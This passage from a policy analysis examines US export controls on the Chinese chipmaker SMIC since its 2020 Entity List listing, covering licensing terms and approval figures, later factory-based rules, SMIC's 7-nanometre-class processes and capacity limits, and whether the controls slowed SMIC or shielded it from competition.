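Changing "uniquely required" to "capable of producing" would have closed the gap for shared tools. The lower-tech threshold would have brought SMIC's existing 14-nanometre production, as well as its future plans, under the presumption of denial.

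McCaul and Rubio also wanted to stop suppliers from avoiding the rule by moving production abroad. BIS had already extended its controls to foreign-made goods for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The two lawmakers asked it to cover any chipmaking equipment for SMIC that contained American technology or was built with it, wherever the factory was.

The letter overstated its case in places. McCaul and Rubio wrote that nearly all sales could continue "without restriction", although every sale needed a licence that officials could refuse. They also cited SMIC's statement that the listing would have no material short-term effect. In the same statement to the Shanghai exchange, SMIC warned of a "major adverse impact" on its development of 10-nanometre and more advanced chips, according to Bloomberg's *SMIC Sees Impact on Advanced Chip Research From U.S. Blacklist* (2020). But McCaul and Rubio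 interpreted "uniquely required" the same way Orrick did seven weeks later.

Commerce replied that it could revisit the restrictions and was "prepared to take such action and amend the entity listing".

### Why Commerce drew a narrower line

Commerce officials defended the terms as preventive. One told reporters on 18 December that SMIC would "certainly" need an American tool to reach production at 10 nanometres and below, and called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline". BIS officials later told industry that they meant to restrict only a small set of chokepoint technologies. On this view, the government could stop SMIC's progress by withholding a few machines while letting American companies keep supplying its older lines. The department also promised exporters a "fair hearing" on their applications and said it was pressing allies to adopt similar restrictions.

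In September 2020 SEMI, the equipment makers' trade group, drafted a letter urging Ross not to list SMIC. According to a Reuters report in China Daily, SEMI said SMIC bought up to $5 billion of American equipment and materials a year and warned that a listing would add to a perception that American supplies were unreliable. In January 2021 it wrote to Gina Raimondo, Ross's incoming successor, to object more broadly to unilateral US controls. According to eeNews Europe, SEMI argued that customers would design American parts out of their products, that foreign competitors would gain, and that the US government would know less about what those products could do. It attached charts showing non-American alternatives for nearly every major type of equipment.

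SEMI's objection is serious, because withholding an American machine achieves little if SMIC can buy a similar one from Japan. But it supports a test based on whether foreign firms sell a substitute, while BIS's "uniquely required" test considers only the nodes at which a tool works. Fuller (2023) reports that Commerce officials, defending later controls, counted eleven kinds of equipment that advanced plants needed and only American firms supplied. On the literal reading of "uniquely required", any of those that also worked at older nodes would have fallen outside the presumption.

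A year after the listing, officials at several agencies wanted to tighten the wording, but Commerce's leaders opposed some of the plans because they would hurt American companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tech Wire Asia (2021). The idea behind "capable of producing" has outlasted the dispute over SMIC's entry. In November 2025, McGuire (2025) urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to restrict sales to all of China of any equipment capable of advanced production. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) likewise proposed controlling tools by their technical performance, with a presumption of denial for the entire country.

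## What the SMIC restrictions did after 2020

### What BIS approved

Under the 2020 terms, licensing officials had discretion over most sales to SMIC, and at first they approved nearly every application they decided. Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS granted 188 licences for sales to SMIC worth nearly $42 billion. Freifeld and Alper (2021), in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, reported these figures from documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released at McCaul's request.

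BIS approved more than 90 percent of the applications. In a letter to the head of BIS, McCaul (2024) wrote that it had denied fewer than 1 percent. Both figures are right, because BIS returned some applications without approving or denying them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* shows that, of 206 applications, BIS approved 188 (91 percent), returned 17 without action (8 percent) and denied one (0.5 percent). BIS can return an application if, for example, it is incomplete or the sale needs no licence.

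Even so, the reported approval rate is probably too high. According to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021), BIS said the count left out pending applications it was going to deny, and including them would have lowered the rate significantly. Nobody outside the government can calculate the corrected rate without the number of those applications.

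The $42 billion is the value of what suppliers had permission to sell, not what they shipped. BIS said that exporters use only about half of all licences. SEMI had estimated that SMIC bought up to $5 billion of American equipment and materials a year, so the approvals covered more than eight years of purchases at that rate. If suppliers used half the approved value over a licence's usual four years, they would have shipped about $5 billion a year, close to SEMI's estimate. This is only a rough check, because BIS's figure refers to the number of licences used, not their dollar value.

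BIS called the figures an "arbitrary snapshot", and the dates make them hard to interpret. The period begins 39 days before the Entity List rule, when suppliers needed a licence only if the September letter or another control required one. It includes the weeks just after the listing, when suppliers suddenly needed licences for goods they had been shipping without them. It also covers Ross's last weeks in office and the first three months of the Biden administration, which kept the Trump-era licensing policy.

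Still, the approvals are about what one would expect from the 2020 terms. Freifeld and Alper reported that 121 of the 188 licences were for non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because SMIC was blacklisted. A former Commerce official in the Trump administration told them that the policy had kept leading-edge technology from SMIC and Huawei without needlessly harming other American exports. The totals are not enough to confirm the official's claim, because they don't show which machines the other 67 licences covered or what SMIC could make with them.

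A later release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), covered every Chinese company on the Entity List. According to the release, BIS approved more than $23 billion of licences for these companies in the first three months of 2022 and denied 8 percent of applications. Many of the companies other than SMIC faced a presumption of denial for all items, so the higher denial rate does not show that BIS had become stricter with SMIC.

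### Which SMIC company was buying

BIS had listed SMIC and ten related companies by name. Companies that BIS had left out, or that SMIC set up later to run factories, were legally separate buyers. A supplier could sell to them without an Entity List licence unless another control applied or the supplier knew that the goods would go on to a listed company.

SMIC's most advanced production line is in a subsidiary, SMIC South. McCaul wrote in 2024 that only this line faced a presumption of denial, while the rest of the group faced "little to no restrictions". He said BIS could refuse a machine for SMIC South but approve the same one for a less restricted SMIC factory joined to it by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed link for moving silicon wafers between buildings. American rules cover the transfer of a machine from one Chinese company to another, but with a bridge SMIC could leave the machine where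 it was, send half-finished wafers across for one step and bring them back.

SMIC South's 7-nanometre chips were not conclusive evidence of export violations, although McCaul considered them a "smoking gun". SMIC could have made them with machines it had bought before the listing, machines from other countries, or American machines that BIS had licensed. McCaul thought BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to build a stockpile. He asked for inspections of every SMIC factory in China, which could have shown where the machines were and how they got there.

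The September 2025 rule on majority-owned affiliates would have closed part of the gap. The rule matters for SMIC because outside investors co-own many of its factories. In the third quarter of 2026, about 34 percent of the group's profit belonged to other shareholders in its subsidiaries, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the latest extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. For now, SMIC's listing does not cover subsidiaries it doesn't name, regardless of how much of them SMIC owns.

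### SMIC's chips since the listing

The Commerce Department meant the 2020 listing to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nanometres and below, but by mid-2022 SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported this at the time. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), by the firm's engineers, describes what followed. Huawei had lost access to TSMC, its previous manufacturer, in late 2020. In late 2023 it returned to making its own phone processors with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC built on N+2, the successor to its first 7-nanometre process, N+1.

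Huawei stayed on SMIC's N+2 process for two more generations of phone chips. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights measured a clear gain in density over N+2 but found N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

Ahmad and Wagner cut open the same family of chips and compared them with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. The SMIC and TSMC chips were about equally dense. SMIC had reduced both the height of its basic circuit cells and the spacing of the transistor gates by 9.5 percent since its N+2 process, so a cell of the same design was about 18 percent smaller.

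SMIC did this without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed how it makes the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor:

1. A deep ultraviolet machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the line itself. This leaves two narrow walls for every original line, 64 nanometres apart.
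3. SMIC repeats the coating and removal on those walls, which halves the spacing again to 32 nanometres.

SMIC therefore uses deposition and etching to form lines that a finer lithography machine could have printed directly. The extra steps reduce the number of wafers a factory can finish, and a film that is slightly too thick misplaces the next set of lines. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that N+3 has a similar density to N6 but does not match it on cost or maturity.

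The finished chips are also well behind the leaders. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of the gap to Huawei's core designs rather than to SMIC.

Huawei has since tried to get more out of the processes available to it. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in October 2026, is the first mass-produced flagship phone chip to use "logic folding" throughout, according to Chu's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026). Logic folding stacks layers of working circuits, and Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that a teardown found such a stack. Stacking shortens the distance signals travel and fits more transistors into the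 same area, but it is not evidence of a finer process than N+3. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, said before the launch that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

### From named buyers to types of factory

In October 2022, a few months after the first reports of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, BIS began requiring a licence for any item subject to the EAR, whoever the buyer was, if the exporter knew it was for making chips at a Chinese factory that produced advanced ones. For logic chips, which process data, the threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres and below. BIS set separate thresholds for memory chips, and applied a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned factories. It also controlled exports of certain chipmaking machines to all of China and restricted the help that American engineers could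 give to advanced factories.

Licensing under the 2022 rule depended on what the factory made, not on which nodes a machine could work at. Read literally, the 2020 terms had left an etching machine for both 14 and 7 nanometres to case-by-case review. The same machine now faced a presumption of denial if it was going to a line making 14-nanometre logic chips, even if SMIC promised never to use it for anything finer. McCaul and Rubio had asked Ross for a 16-nanometre threshold two years earlier.

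The weak point of a factory-based control is deciding where one factory ends and the next begins. McCaul was worried about wafer bridges because a plant making only 28-nanometre chips could still receive machines that an advanced plant could not.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says chip controls have expanded progressively since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The later rules also applied to factories outside China. In January 2025 BIS told chipmakers to presume that any logic chip at 16 nanometres or below was a controlled data-centre chip unless they had grounds to treat it otherwise. This was meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips from foreign manufacturers under another description.

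*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, a 2026 article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报 (Economic Observer), describes how Chinese designers dealt with the presumption. They could ask BIS in advance to rule that a chip was not controlled. They could also have the foreign factory, or a packaging company that BIS had approved, certify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Most phone processors were under that limit, and some makers of car and server chips changed their designs to meet it.

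On 19 November 2026 BIS ended the transistor-count routes for companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. A Chinese designer now needs either a BIS classification for the chip or a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The rule affects far more than AI processors, because phones, cars and optical network equipment all use chips at 16 nanometres and below.

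Chip designers that already had classifications said their production was continuing. Other designers faced possible disruption. The Economic Observer cited market reports that TSMC had suspended orders at 16 nanometres and below from affected Chinese customers, though TSMC said it did not comment on market rumours. The newspaper also cited reports that Samsung had told some customers it was holding back chips under review. A product director at a Shenzhen chip company expected BIS to approve most consumer and ordinary automotive chips, but could not predict how long approval would take.

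China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) expected the rule to hurt companies that build AI models but benefit domestic makers of AI chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of large foreign data centres, which gives them another reason to buy domestic chips.

### Full factories and scarce AI chips

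SMIC had little room for these orders. In the third quarter of 2026, it ran its factories at 97.3 percent of capacity and took in a record $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier. Customers in China provided 90.8 percent of that revenue, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Profit for SMIC's own shareholders more than doubled, to $428 million.

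Most of this output is not AI processors. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the stronger-than-expected quarter to the chips that surround them, such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Advanced capacity is much scarcer. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) considered this shortage a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips. By late November, customers had already taken nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, according to Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted by 经济观察报. Lin did not expect substantial new capacity until the second half.

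AI processors use up this capacity quickly because they are large. Suppose, for illustration, that a process leaves 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. About 76 percent of phone chips the size of the Kirin 9030, at 140 square millimetres, would have no defects, compared with 30 percent of AI chips measuring 600 square millimetres. Ignoring waste at the edges, a 300-millimetre wafer would yield about 380 good phone chips or 35 good AI chips. Manufacturers recover some of the loss by switching off the damaged parts of a chip and selling it at a lower specification.

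Lin thought high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, was an even tighter limit on China's output of AI systems than SMIC's advanced capacity. If that is right, more 7-nanometre wafers would not produce many more systems until China obtained more of this memory.

SMIC couldn't expand quickly. Zhao told investors that sought-after machines were taking 16 to 24 months to arrive, and some longer. He blamed the delays on chipmakers everywhere expanding at the same time. Export controls may have made the wait worse, but American and Taiwanese chipmakers were competing for equipment too.

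### Did the controls slow SMIC or protect it?

The technical record is good evidence that controls held SMIC back. SMIC has reached the density of an older TSMC process by a longer and more expensive route, and it cannot make enough large chips to meet Chinese demand. Ahmad and Wagner judge that controls "forced a different path" but did not stop SMIC and Huawei from shipping advanced chips.

James (2026) argued in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that American sanctions had given SMIC a "captive AI market". Chinese designers who cannot use TSMC have few alternatives, so SMIC has been able to raise its prices. Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst quoted by Ma, called the shift to domestic chips unstoppable whatever Washington does.

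Both can be true, since a company can fall behind technically and still earn more from customers who have nowhere else to go. It is harder to tell whether the extra money will eventually make up for the missing machines. It may pay for better processes and Chinese equipment, but earning it can also set back research in the short run. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC cut back its engineering and research wafers to fill urgent orders.

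SMIC's record sales also do not prove that sanctions protected it, because demand was strong at other chipmakers too. Hua Hong, a Chinese manufacturer that specialises in older kinds of chips, ran at 102.9 percent of its rated capacity in the same quarter, and TSMC could not meet demand for its advanced processes. SMIC would probably have had a good year in this market even without export controls, though perhaps with more foreign customers and lower prices.

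The effect of the listing that Ross announced is even harder to isolate. The best period to examine is December 2020 to October 2022, before BIS added the factory-based control. SMIC shipped its first 7-nanometre chips during those 22 months, so the listing did not keep it above 10 nanometres. It may still have delayed those chips or reduced the number SMIC could make. To find out, researchers would need SMIC's production plans from before the listing and the dates it ordered and installed the machines on its advanced lines. They would also need BIS's licence decisions for individual tools, including the applications it returned or left pending. If SMIC had most of the machines before December 2020, the listing came too late to stop the first 7-nanometre chips. If they arrived afterwards under licence, the weakness was in the listing's terms or in how BIS applied them.
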